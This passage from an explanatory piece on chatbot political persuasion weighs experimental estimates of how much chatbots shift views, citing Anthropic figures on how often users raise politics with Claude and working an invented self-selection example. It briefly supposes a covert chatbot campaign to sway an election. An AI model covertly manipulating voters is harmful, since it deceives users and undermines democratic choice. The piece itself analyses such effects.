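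The lack of visible results is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. A shift of one percentage point would be very hard to detect among everything else that affects an election, and a covert campaign would try not to leave traces. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla note that an effect as small as the one they found could still matter in a close race.

People also choose what they discuss with a chatbot, whereas researchers running an experiment assign the topic to people who might never have brought it up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite Anthropic figures showing that about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent, and only one conversation in 10,000 included a request for a recommendation on how to vote. They also expect that the users who bring up politics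 are mostly those who follow it closely, who seldom change their views easily.

An invented example shows how much this self-selection could matter. Suppose a tenth of users are highly engaged and move 5 points when a chatbot argues against them, while everyone else moves 10. An experiment on a cross-section of users would find an average effect of 9.5 points. But if the engaged tenth start 60 percent of political conversations, the average effect per conversation in ordinary use would be 7 points. On these assumptions, self-selection reduces the effect by about a quarter. Much more of the effect is lost because most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot.

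The calculation also assumes that the chatbot argues against the user. In ordinary use, someone with a firm view can ask for arguments that support it, or end the conversation when the chatbot makes an argument they dislike.
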